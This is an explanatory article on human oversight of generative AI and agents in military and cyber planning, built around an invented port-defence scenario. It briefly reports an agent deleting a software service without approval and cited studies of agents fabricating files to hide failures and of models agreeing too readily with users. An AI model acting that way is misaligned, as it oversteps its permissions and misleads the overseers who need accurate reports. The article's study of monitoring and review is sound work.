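# Human Oversight of Generative AI in Military and Cyber Operations Planning

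## How staffs plan and where generative AI enters

Human oversight of generative AI in military planning means that people check, correct, approve or stop what an AI system produces or does while a staff plans a mission. Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images in response to a written request. The most important kind for planning is the large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users in the US military at roughly 80,000 in early 2025 and 1.7 million in September 2026. Staffs use these tools to summarise orders, draft estimates and set out options. Commanders still approve the plans and are responsible for them.

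### From the order to the plan

*Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) defines a military decision-making process as a structured way of developing, evaluating and carrying out solutions to a military problem. Armies divide the process differently (the US Army has seven steps), but the sequence of work is much the same everywhere.

In an invented example, a cyber protection team, a small military unit that defends networks, receives an operations order from its headquarters. The order directs the team to keep intruders out of a commercial port's cargo systems for ten days while army vehicles load onto ships there, without delaying civilian traffic. The team has yet to write its operations plan, setting out how it will carry out the order.

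The team's commander reads the order with a planner and sets a timetable. They then begin mission analysis, in which the staff states its tasks, limits, facts, assumptions and risks before anyone proposes a solution. The planner lists the tasks, including those the order only implies, such as getting the port operator's permission to install sensors. An intelligence analyst describes who might attack and how. Network analysts map the systems, and a legal adviser at headquarters explains what the team may not do. By the end they have established, among other things, the fact that the cranes run on their own control network, the assumption that nothing outside the port connects to that network, and the limit that only the operator may alter the crane controllers.

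Next the staff develops courses of action, which are candidate ways of carrying out the mission. The team could hunt for intruders across the whole business network, cut the link between that network and the cranes, which is safer but slows loading, or leave every link up and tighten remote access. The staff plays through each option, with one analyst acting as the intruder, and then compares the options on criteria the commander has approved: time to set up, disruption to cargo, and the chance of finding an intruder who is already inside. The commander chooses one, merges two, or tells the staff to start again. Once the commander has settled on a course of action, the planner writes the plan, which covers who does what and when, who may order a disconnection, and how the team reports.

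Suppose the assumption about the cranes is wrong because a maintenance contractor installed a remote connection in the spring. All three options will contain the same mistake, but the comparison will still be tidy and the plan will still read well. This kind of error is easiest to catch during mission analysis and hardest to notice in the finished document, where nobody is examining the assumption any more. So it matters a good deal at which step an AI system enters and at which step a person checks its output.

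In the comparison step, staffs can rely too heavily on numbers. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, gives the example of the Vietnam War, when the Pentagon measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and in a later study by General Douglas Kinnard, only 2 percent of American commanders thought the measure effective. Gallitelli still sees value in calculation. He cites work on a database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991 in which force ratios and rates of advance help explain who won, alongside surprise, morale and cohesion, which are much harder to score. His history concerns human staffs, so it applies to language models only by analogy. But an AI system can fill a comparison table with plausible scores in seconds, which makes it easier for staffs to rely too heavily on numbers.

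### What changes when the operation is in cyberspace

A staff planning a road march works with distances, loads and weather, and with planning tables that earlier staffs have corrected over decades. Cyber planners have little comparable information.

The tempo also typically differs between defensive and offensive planning. An intruder with a foothold can move from machine to machine in minutes, so a defensive plan consists largely of decisions made in advance, such as which connections the watch officer may cut without asking for approval. In offensive planning, gaining covert access to an adversary's network may take months, while the effect may take seconds once a commander orders it. The access can be lost in the meantime if the adversary replaces a server for unrelated reasons. Using the access also often reveals it, so the planner has to weigh the effect against the intelligence the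 access was providing.

The effects of cyber operations are hard to predict and confirm. How malicious code behaves depends on how the target machines are set up at the time and what else they connect to. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the US and British governments attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The shipping firm Maersk was among them and had to halt work at port terminals on several continents.

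Civilians own most of the systems involved in cyber operations. At the invented port, the operator, the crane manufacturer and an internet provider each control part of what the team must defend, and the team can do very little without their consent. An attacker's route to a military target may pass through commercial networks that hospitals also use, which is one reason offensive plans usually need higher-level approval and earlier legal review than defensive plans do.

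The public record of land campaigns is enormous, but governments keep most offensive cyber plans secret, so an AI model trained on public text probably had few real examples to learn from. A cyber plan also depends heavily on the current state of particular machines, which general training text doesn't provide.

### How a planning aid works

A planning aid is software that helps a staff analyse a mission, draft a plan or compare options. The aids discussed here are built around a language model. On its own, the model can turn a forty-page order into a list of tasks. However, it produces fluent text whether or not the content is true, and its training does not cover the files on a military network.

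Developers deal with the second problem through retrieval. When the planner asks what the crane network connects to, a search program finds relevant passages in the unit's documents and adds them to the question, and the model uses them to write its answer. The first tool on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI site, combines retrieval with Google Search. The Department of War (the name President Trump gave the Defense Department by executive order in 2025) promised in its launch announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), that this would "ensure outputs are reliable". That promise is too strong, because retrieval cannot bring the unit's documents up to date. If the newest diagram in the files predates the contractor's connection, the aid may well wrongly report that the cranes are isolated and cite the diagram as its source. *Hegseth introduces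 department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) notes that the tool carries a reminder to double-check everything it provides.

The model can also use tools. It writes a request in a fixed format, an ordinary program (a scheduler, a map, a network scanner) runs the request, and the result goes back to the model. Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each piece of text it produces, so it must go wrong on tasks that need more computation than that. Defense One reported his argument in *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. The limit matters less when a conventional program does the heavy calculation, but it is still a good reason to have a scheduler, rather than the model, work out whether twelve people can cover three shifts.

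An AI agent is a language model set up to work towards a goal in several steps, using tools and documents, without a prompt for each step. The model selects a step, calls a tool and uses the result to select the next one, until it reaches the goal or a stopping rule ends the run. Developers can also connect several agents with separate roles. For the port, one might extract tasks from the order, another draft courses of action, a third play the intruder and a fourth compare the draft with the order. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that a US Army task force has "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team of agents. Separate roles do not make the agents' checks independent. If all four agents run on the same model and search the same files, the checking agent will probably also accept the outdated diagram.

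Researchers define human-machine teaming as an arrangement in which people and AI systems depend on each other's work to complete a shared task. This is narrower than Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's usage when he told his workforce that AI "should be your teammate". The definition covers a team whose analysts act on an AI agent's alerts while the agent waits for their approval before its next step, but not an officer who has a chatbot tidy a paragraph.

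### Drafting, recommending and carrying out

What a person has to check depends on what the aid is doing. If it drafts text, oversight is a kind of editing in which the planner compares the draft with the order and the source documents. This works tolerably well for checking what the draft says. Omissions are harder to catch because the planner must know the order well enough to notice what is missing.

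If the aid recommends a course of action, proofreading is not enough, because every sentence can be accurate while the ranking of options is poor. The commander needs to know which options the aid discarded and how it weighted the criteria, and can judge the recommendation better after forming a view of the problem. Hochfellner therefore wants military schools to build compulsory reflection phases into planning exercises to guard against automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants.

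If the aid can act on its own output, for example by disabling a port employee's account, the main questions are whether it needs permission and whether the action can be reversed. A system with a person in the loop cannot proceed until that person approves, while a system with a person on the loop proceeds as the person watches and can intervene. On-the-loop oversight helps only if the person can notice a mistake and stop it in time. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) recounts a civilian case in which an Amazon agent reportedly deleted a software service to rebuild it, without having to ask anyone, and caused a 13-hour outage. The case involved software maintenance rather than planning, but it shows what can happen when an irreversible action does not require approval.

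In practice these uses overlap. A drafted line such as "disconnect the gateway at 0200" becomes an action as soon as a tired watch officer follows it. A one-page summary of fifty reports is already a recommendation about what matters.

A staff has to decide how much to automate across the staff as a whole, as well as for each product. Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, draws on his own work as a Pentagon staff officer and divides staff work into five stages: a requirement arrives, someone assigns it, a staff officer analyses it, the officer produces a paper or briefing, and someone follows it through. He argues that too little automation leaves the old process in place, while too much erodes critical thinking and the chain of accountability. He also warns about uneven automation, where teams that depend on each other work at very different speeds. At the port, an aid might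 give the planner three courses of action in five minutes while the legal adviser still needs two days to review them, which puts the pressure on the adviser.

### What the US military has fielded

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini, available to about three million service members, civilians and contractors. The department has cleared it for sensitive but unclassified information, so the planner could not paste in the port team's order if it were secret.

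Staffs gained agents in March 2026, according to the date on Google's announcement (Kelly 2026, *Gemini for Government*). Agent Designer lets staff describe an assistant in plain language, and the software builds it. These agents can perform multi-step tasks, draw on several data sources and be shared between teams, according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*. By mid-April users had built more than 103,000 agents and were running about 180,000 sessions a week, an official told Breaking Defense. That is fewer than two sessions per agent a week, and because popular agents can account for thousands each, many others must get very little use. Some of the most popular agents draft staff estimates, the formal assessments of what an operation will require, which are planning work in the strict sense. A person should review each draft before submitting it, but session counts don't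 measure how carefully people do this.

On 31 August 2026 the department added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok to its generative AI portal and listed planning among ChatGPT's uses, as Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Anthropic's Claude was due to join them until the company insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. The Pentagon refused the terms and ordered Anthropic's products out of its national security systems. By September about 90 percent of Anthropic's work on those systems had moved to other suppliers, including everything on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for command and targeting, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads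 off Anthropic by October*. Such changes complicate oversight because a staff that has learned where one model tends to go wrong may have to learn this again for the next.

The usage figures for September do not agree. Mazol put the total at 1.7 million people, about half a million of them using generative AI nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher figure, which a top defence official claimed a day or so later. By either count, most of the workforce has tried it. Habits vary. One official told Vincent that everyone on the team must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil at all. This is hard to reconcile with Agent Designer, unless the official meant agents that connect to email and other software, which the official also said was impossible.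 Mazol also said that the department would extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks, where much operational planning takes place.

Agent Network is a separate project and comes closer to command decisions. The Department of War's January 2026 strategy set its scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it), according to the department's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. The department launched the project on 25 June 2026 with three regional commands as partners. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. They do not select or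 strike targets on their own, and commanders "remain in charge of every decision".

Most of that announcement concerns targeting rather than planning, although MeriTalk, a trade news site, lists operational planning among the department's intended uses. In terms of the port example, the agents recommend and people decide. The announcement promises testing and oversight throughout development, but it does not explain how a commander would learn which findings the agents left out. It also promises options within seconds, which does not include the time needed to check them. It is unclear how far the project has got. In September the Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs it, still described it as "agent development and experimentation". A defence intelligence security official from outside the programme told Defense One that agents were spreading through many offices at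 once, and that tracking each one's performance was already a major challenge.

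## What theory predicts when people and AI agents share planning work

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by whether it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe. By this standard, having a person check every plan is not enough if the staff still approves bad ones. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to reduce harm. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection requires the person to spot inadequate output and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires the person to intervene when the output is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, well enough that person and system together do better than either alone. Planning staffs usually need at least error detection, because a flawed plan may give no sign that anyone should take over.

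The theories that predict how well people will share planning work with AI agents come mostly from factories, cockpits and hospitals. They give planning staffs reason to expect certain problems, but they don't measure how large those problems are in planning.

### Levels of autonomy and the slider

A common way to divide work between people and machines is to rank systems by how much they do alone. *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) does this for software that helps doctors choose treatments. The planning examples in the table are invented.

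| Level | Arrangement | Example in drug dosing | Possible equivalent in planning | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | Standard care | The staff plans unaided | Human |
| 1 | AI suggests decisions | Doctors can see a recommended dose | The aid proposes courses of action | Human |
| 2 | AI decides under permanent human oversight | AI changes doses while doctors keep checking | The aid updates the current plan while a planner watches | Human |
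| 3 | AI decides without continuous oversight, with a human as backup | AI changes doses and alerts doctors when uncertain | The aid reassigns analysts and calls the planner when uncertain | AI |
| 4 | AI decides with no human backup | AI changes doses alone | The aid revises the plan and issues orders alone | AI |

Level 0 is the baseline. Festor and colleagues want developers to compare the performance of every other level with work done without AI.

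Most planning aids are at level 1. Festor and colleagues expect a fault at this level to do little harm because doctors can ignore the advice, but they add that the team should still be able to function without the system. A staff that has let an aid draft its last twenty plans may be formally free to ignore the twenty-first but unable to write an alternative in time.

At level 3, the system must recognise when its output might be wrong and ask for help. An aid that relies on the outdated diagram of the port would probably fail this requirement, because nothing in the diagram shows that a connection is missing.

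Festor and colleagues stress that a level of autonomy is meaningful only for a given task in a given setting, since mowing a lawn badly has milder consequences than letting a car drift out of its lane. A planning staff may use the same tool for a dozen tasks in an afternoon, so a single level for the whole tool is not very informative. Sarjakivi and Moilanen (2026), in *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, propose that an experienced operator should adjust autonomy for each decision, as if moving a slider. They borrow from a theory of leadership in which managers give subordinates more or less freedom depending on the task, because someone who can make one kind of decision alone may still need help with another. Their study compared AI-generated plans with those of expert teams but did not test the slider.

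The timing of changes to the setting also matters. *Self-Healing by design* (2026), a paper on networks that recover from attacks by themselves, recommends starting with low autonomy and raising it as the system becomes more capable. Developers would set the thresholds in the design phase, based on how much risk the owner will accept. Running a network is a different task from planning, but the contrast with the slider is useful because an operator under time pressure may want to raise autonomy just when the situation is least familiar. A compromise would let the operator lower the setting freely but raise it only within limits that the commander set beforehand.

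Lower autonomy isn't always safer. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during carrier catapult launches. The flight computer sets the angle precisely, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy could make this a rule because a launch is short, repeated and easy to measure. Few staffs have comparable evidence about whether they or their planning aid are better at a given task.

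### A delegation test for planning tasks

Sarjakivi and Moilanen suggest deciding how far to move the slider by asking what a manager would ask before delegating to a junior colleague. The questions are how much error and delay is acceptable, how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be, and whether the staff can add controls or limit the resulting damage. Sarjakivi and Moilanen set no scores or thresholds, so the answers depend on judgement.

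At the port, the planner has to extract a list of tasks from the order. A few hours' delay does little harm, and the team can easily correct a wrong entry while mission analysis is still under way. A missing entry does more harm. If nobody notices that the team needs the port operator's permission to install sensors, the whole timetable slips. The planner can guard against this by writing a list before looking at the agent's and then comparing the two. If the planner does this, it is reasonable to have the agent produce a draft.

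Mistakes in a shift roster are easier to correct than mistakes in team size. If the agent puts too few analysts on the night shift, the team will notice within a day or so and move people, and a scheduling program can check the arithmetic. But the commander has to request people in advance and may not get more later. In Sarjakivi and Moilanen's comparison, agents proposed much smaller teams than the human experts used. So the agent could arrange the shifts while the planner works out how many people to request.

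The plan must also state whether the watch officer may cut the link between the business network and the cranes without asking anyone. An officer who can act alone could stop the loading over a false alarm, but waiting for permission may give an intruder time to reach the cranes. The staff has days to settle the rule during planning, while the officer would have only minutes to decide during an attack. The team can rehearse the disconnection with the port operator and measure how long a restart takes. An agent can collect evidence to inform the rule, but the commander and the port operator should set it.

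Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, expect a different division of work, in which future command systems may prepare orders and plans with little human oversight while people keep critical decisions and assessments that require judgement. The disconnection rule shows why this division is difficult to apply. The rule is a critical decision, but it would reach the commander as one line in a document the system had prepared.

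A related weakness of the delegation test is that the staff must estimate how serious a mistake would be before anyone has made it. The assumption that nothing outside the port connects to the crane network looks like a minor entry in the mission analysis, so a sensible operator might well leave it to the agent.

### What each side needs from the other

Levels and sliders both measure how much the AI does alone. Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, whose work Sarjakivi and Moilanen cite, start instead from what they call interdependence, the mutual dependence that defines human-machine teaming. For each step, a designer asks what each party must be able to see of the other's work, how well it must be able to predict the other's actions, and how it can redirect the other when necessary.

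Imagine two planning aids for the port team. One returns a ranked list of three courses of action. The other also lists the assumptions behind each option, with the date of the document that supports each assumption, and lets the planner strike out an assumption and repeat the comparison. Both are at level 1 on Festor and colleagues' scale. But the planner is much more likely to catch the crane error with the dated list, since a diagram from before the spring will stand out. The aid also depends on the planner, because it has no information about the contractor's connection until someone who has talked to the port operator enters it.

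This way of thinking also makes it harder to divide work solely by what people and machines are each good at. Sarjakivi and Moilanen advise human operators to concentrate on the physical and human problems of carrying out a plan, such as late responses, inaccurate communication and poor visibility of events. The advice is reasonable, but a planner who focuses only on these problems may lose track of the technical reasoning and fail to see which part of the plan a late response undermines.

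Interdependence takes more work to apply than levels of autonomy because someone has to go through each task step by step, and the result is not a number that a regulation or contract can specify. Levels are still useful for stating who may approve what, but they are less useful for changes during an operation. If a commander lowers an agent's autonomy because something looks wrong, the planner who takes over needs a current picture of the operation but had little reason to maintain one while the agent was doing the work.

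### The irony of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Automation can make the remaining human work both more important and more difficult. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. A failure usually means that the process is behaving abnormally, so the operator needs more skill than usual, but that skill has faded because the machine has been doing the work.

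Bainbridge distinguished knowledge of how a process works from knowledge of its current state. People learn how a process works through practice and feedback, and recall it less easily if they seldom use that knowledge. Knowledge of the current state takes time to build up, which is why operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening. Mission analysis serves a similar purpose in planning. Staff who receive a finished analysis from an agent may not learn what they would have learned by writing it.

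Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. That figure does not carry over to reviewing plans, because reading a plan is more engaging than watching a dial. She also observed that operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, which probably does apply to plan review. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. They could likewise sign an AI-drafted plan without noticing what it says.

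She also called it impossible for operators to monitor a computer that was installed because human judgement wasn't good enough, since they have no firm basis for deciding when it is wrong. She recommended that a computer whose decisions people must check in detail should use methods, and work at a pace, that they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Some planning work is easier to check, because anyone can compare a claim with the order or telephone the port operator. But a planner who receives a ranking of fifty courses of action from thousands of simulated runs has much the same problem as Bainbridge's operator.

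Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because people so rarely have to intervene. This creates a difficulty for the slider, because Sarjakivi and Moilanen expect mature agents to let organisations run several operations at once with fewer or less experienced people, yet they also want an experienced operator to control it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Today's senior planners likewise learned to plan without generative AI.

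### Whether agents wear down the skills of their overseers

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They argue that extended use of agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them, and that current products make this worse.

Some argue that people need to supervise AI agents while they run because agents can take costly or irreversible actions, developers cannot test every sequence of steps in advance, and checking the final output misses some errors. This argument is convincing for agents that act on live systems, but less so for an agent that only writes a plan, because staff can examine the plan before anyone carries it out. Even then, staff may not be able to tell from the finished plan which documents the agent failed to open.

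Their next premise is that this supervision demands more attention than people can sustain. Users have to pursue their own goals while following a rapid stream of plans, tool requests and intermediate results, and approving one step after another. Eventually they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The evidence includes a 2026 study by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu of experienced software developers overseeing coding agents. The developers took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. Their situation was fairly close to that of a planning staff, since they were professionals supervising agents in their own field. If anything, the developers had an easier job, because they could run the code, while a staff can't run an operation to see whether the plan works.

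The evidence that people lose skills by using AI is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study that raised concern that endoscopists become less skilled at colonoscopy after working with AI. Such a study cannot rule out that other changes during the same period caused any decline. They also cite early evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That might mean only that the task was easier, and it doesn't establish a lasting loss of skill. Neither study involved planners or AI agents. Bainbridge's point that unused skills fade is still a good reason to expect some loss, but these studies don't show how fast a planning staff would lose its skills.

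The last part of the argument is a feedback loop. Developers often train and assess models using human approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility, but they have evidence for parts of it, including studies in which users preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily, and others in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. Whether the loop would operate in military planning depends on whether suppliers train their models on military users' approvals.

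One objection that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Some older evidence supports the objection. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined call workers who decided which reports to a child-welfare hotline deserved investigation while their software sometimes displayed the wrong risk score. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the workers accepted for investigation almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30 percent of the others. They could do this because they had other information about the cases. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the wider research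 as mixed, with some operators catching errors and others relying too much on the system. The hotline study suggests that a planner who has visited the port may catch errors that a planner with only the agent's documents would miss.

Mitchell and colleagues agree only in part with another objection, that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They point out that explanations can be wrong or can lead users to settle on an opinion too early, and that no interface prevents fatigue at the end of a long session. Others expect oversight to become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned with human intentions. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that user approval is a poor measure of it. Even a planning agent with perfectly good aims may need oversight, because it can work from an outdated diagram.

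Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers make users think at important points, for instance by having them record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Agents should ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, and should present related steps together so the reviewer can assess them as a whole. Organisations should schedule breaks, have staff regularly do the work without AI, and choose reviewers who do not benefit from approving the output. They could also track whether people approve more quickly as the work gets more complicated, or plant known errors to see who catches them.

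These measures are mostly proposals, and they have drawbacks. Unaided practice takes time the aid was supposed to save, monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and early evidence suggests that users dislike systems that restrain their reliance on AI. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. A staff could reduce that risk by planting errors only in exercises and telling reviewers about this beforehand. Kahn thinks armed forces may be better placed than companies to manage such measures, since they have unusual control over how their people train and work.

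Armies also already have a suitable procedure in the back briefing, which Madison and colleagues describe. In it, subordinate commanders explain in detail how they intend to carry out a mission and manage its risks. A commander could ask the planner to brief an AI-drafted plan this way without consulting the AI. If the planner can't explain how the team knows that the cranes are isolated, the plan should be reviewed again.

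### A simple model of review

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a problem of signal detection, in which a person tries to tell bad outputs from good ones and can err by accepting a bad one or rejecting a good one. The following examples use illustrative numbers to show how a better planning aid and a less attentive reviewer might offset each other.

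Suppose that a share p of an aid's plans is flawed. Reviewers catch a share d of the flawed plans and wrongly reject a share f of the sound ones. Out of 100 plans, let 30 be flawed (p = 0.3). If d = 0.7, reviewers catch 21 of these and accept 9. If f = 0.1, they reject 7 of the 70 sound plans and accept 63. They have then accepted 72 plans, of which 9, or 12.5 percent, are flawed. In general, the chance that an accepted plan is flawed is:

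p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table keeps f at 0.1 and varies the other two numbers.

| Flawed plans before review (p) | Flawed plans caught (d) | Accepted plans that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 70% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 20% | 9.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 18.2% |

If the aid improves so that only 10 percent of its plans are flawed and reviewers stay as alert as before, the risk falls to 3.6 percent. But Bainbridge's argument implies that d may fall along with p, because people pay less attention to a system that seldom fails. If reviewers now catch only a fifth of the flawed plans, the risk is 9.0 percent, which is still below the original 12.5 percent, but most of the gain from the better aid is lost. Review then lowers the risk by only one percentage point, since accepting every plan unread would give a risk of 10 percent.

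A smaller improvement in the aid can leave the staff worse off than before. If 20 percent of plans are flawed, the risk exceeds the original 12.5 percent once reviewers catch fewer than about 49 percent of the flawed ones. So the staff can't tell from a new model's accuracy alone whether the plans they approve will be safer.

Telling reviewers to be more suspicious helps only up to a point, because they will also reject more sound plans. In the original example, suppose stricter reviewers catch 85 percent of flawed plans but reject 30 percent of sound ones. The risk that an approved plan is flawed falls from 12.5 to 8.4 percent, while the number of rejected plans rises from 28 to about 47 in every 100. Better information, such as the date of each source document, could raise d without leading reviewers to reject more sound plans.

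A second reviewer with the same success rates would reduce the original 12.5 percent to 4.5 percent if the two made their mistakes independently, but they won't if both rely on the old diagram. The model also treats every flaw equally, although a misspelt unit name matters far less than an unguarded connection. A staff could estimate d by planting errors in exercises, but the estimate would be too high if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones.

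Review also takes time. If an aid saves S minutes of drafting and produces n options that each need t extra minutes of checking, the net saving is S − nt. Suppose the port team normally spends six hours drafting three courses of action, and the aid produces ten in ten minutes, saving 350 minutes. If each option needs 35 minutes of extra checking, checking all ten uses up the entire saving. With three options, the team would still save 245 minutes. A staff under pressure may keep all ten and spend less time on each, which will probably lower d.

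The amount of review needed can also differ between systems that look equally accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76 percent, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. The figures don't come from military planning, but they give staffs a reason to measure reviewing time as well as accuracy when choosing a planning aid.

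## Who answers for an AI-assisted plan

Even careful review will miss some flawed plans, and when one does harm, somebody will ask who was responsible. "Responsible" can mean at least four things. People can be responsible because they did the task, like the planner who lists the systems to defend. They can have the authority to approve the result, which in a military staff usually belongs to the commander. They can be answerable to superiors, who may demand an explanation and end their careers. And they can be legally liable, so that a court can punish them or order them to pay compensation.

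The person who answers for a mistake is often not the person who made it. A navy may relieve a captain whose ship ran aground while the captain was asleep, even if the captain broke no law. AI agents widen this gap between doing the work and answering for it. An agent can do much of the drafting, but it has no authority, career or legal standing, so people have to answer for work that no person did.

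### A plan that leaves out a hospital

The port team's plan lets the watch officer cut the port's outside data line if an intruder gets in. Suppose the planner asks a planning aid which civilian services depend on that line. The city hospital needs it to reach patient records, but the network inventory lists the hospital's connection under the name of the company that manages its buildings. The aid searches the inventory for hospitals, clinics and emergency services, finds nothing, and writes that no critical civilian service depends on the line. The commander approves the plan. On the sixth night an intruder gets in and the watch officer cuts the line, as the plan allows. The hospital loses access to its records for nine hours and postpones operations.

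The contractor that supplied the data compiled the inventory and knew that it listed customers by billing name. The contractor could have added a column for customer type, but had little reason to unless someone had mentioned that a planning aid would search the file for hospitals.

The aid's developer could not have known about this hospital, but testing would have shown that when the aid's search finds nothing, it writes that none exist. The developer could have made it write "none found in these documents" instead and list its search terms.

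Whether anyone asks suppliers and developers about such things depends partly on how the military buys software. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an invented AI programme and a conventional one through the planning phase of the Pentagon's main route for acquiring software. They found the core guidance weak or absent on governing training data, tracing a model's origins and deciding when to retrain it. Guidance on human oversight existed, but in supplementary documents that each programme office has to interpret for itself. They studied documents, so their findings don't show what a good office does on its own initiative, and the finding on training data doesn't directly cover the port inventory, which is reference material. Still, an office that isn't prompted to ask where a model's data came from probably won't ask how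 an inventory names its customers.

The planner ran the planning aid and edited its draft. One call to the internet provider would have revealed the hospital, but nothing in the draft suggested calling. A search that finds nothing also gives the planner no source passage to check.

The staff lead, who organises the planning, knew less about the data line but more about the review. The lead scheduled two people to spend an hour each comparing the draft with the order, but assigned nobody to look for what was missing. The lead could have asked one of them to list the dependent services without the aid.

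The commander had the most power over the plan, despite knowing less about the network than anyone else involved. The one-page summary repeated the aid's sentence. The commander could have asked who had confirmed it independently of the aid, or withheld permission to cut the line until the internet provider answered.

| Party | Part in the task | Authority over the plan | Answerable to | Likely legal exposure |
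|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Compiled the inventory | None | Its customer, under a contract | Breach of contract, if the contract covered labelling |
| Developer | Built the search and set how the aid words its answers | None | The office that bought the aid | Contract claims, perhaps claims over a defective design |
| Planner | Ran the aid and edited the draft | None | Staff lead | Military discipline for neglect |
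| Staff lead | Set the review schedule | Can return the draft or forward it | Commander | Military discipline for neglect |
| Commander | Chose the course of action | Approves or rejects | Higher headquarters | Military discipline, and criminal liability in narrow circumstances |

In the US, the developer has some protection from liability. In a 1988 case about a helicopter's escape hatch, the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that the contractor knew about but the government did not. If a court applied this rule to planning aids, a developer that had noticed the flat denials and did not tell the government could lose the protection.

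### What US policy covers

The best-known US rule on military autonomy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it does not cover the port team's planning aid. The weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, although some supervised defensive systems are exempt. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites an earlier government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of judgement suits every weapon.

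The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. An aid that drafts a cyber defence plan is not a weapon, and an agent that could carry out the plan on the network would fall under the cyber exclusion. The cyber exclusion dates from the original 2012 version. When the directive was reissued in 2023, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told DefenseScoop that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive.

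Decision-support systems fall outside the directive for a different reason. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that policymakers have paid these systems little attention because they presume that a system which only informs a decision leaves human judgement intact. They reject this presumption because the system has already narrowed the choices by the time a person starts to judge. The hospital example supports them, since the commander was free to choose among several options, but all of them contained the same omission. A simpler explanation for the directive's scope is that it began as a weapons rule in 2012, when no software could draft a staff plan in fluent prose. Either way, the directive requires two rounds of senior review for a missile that selects its own targets and none for the system that helped plan the mission.

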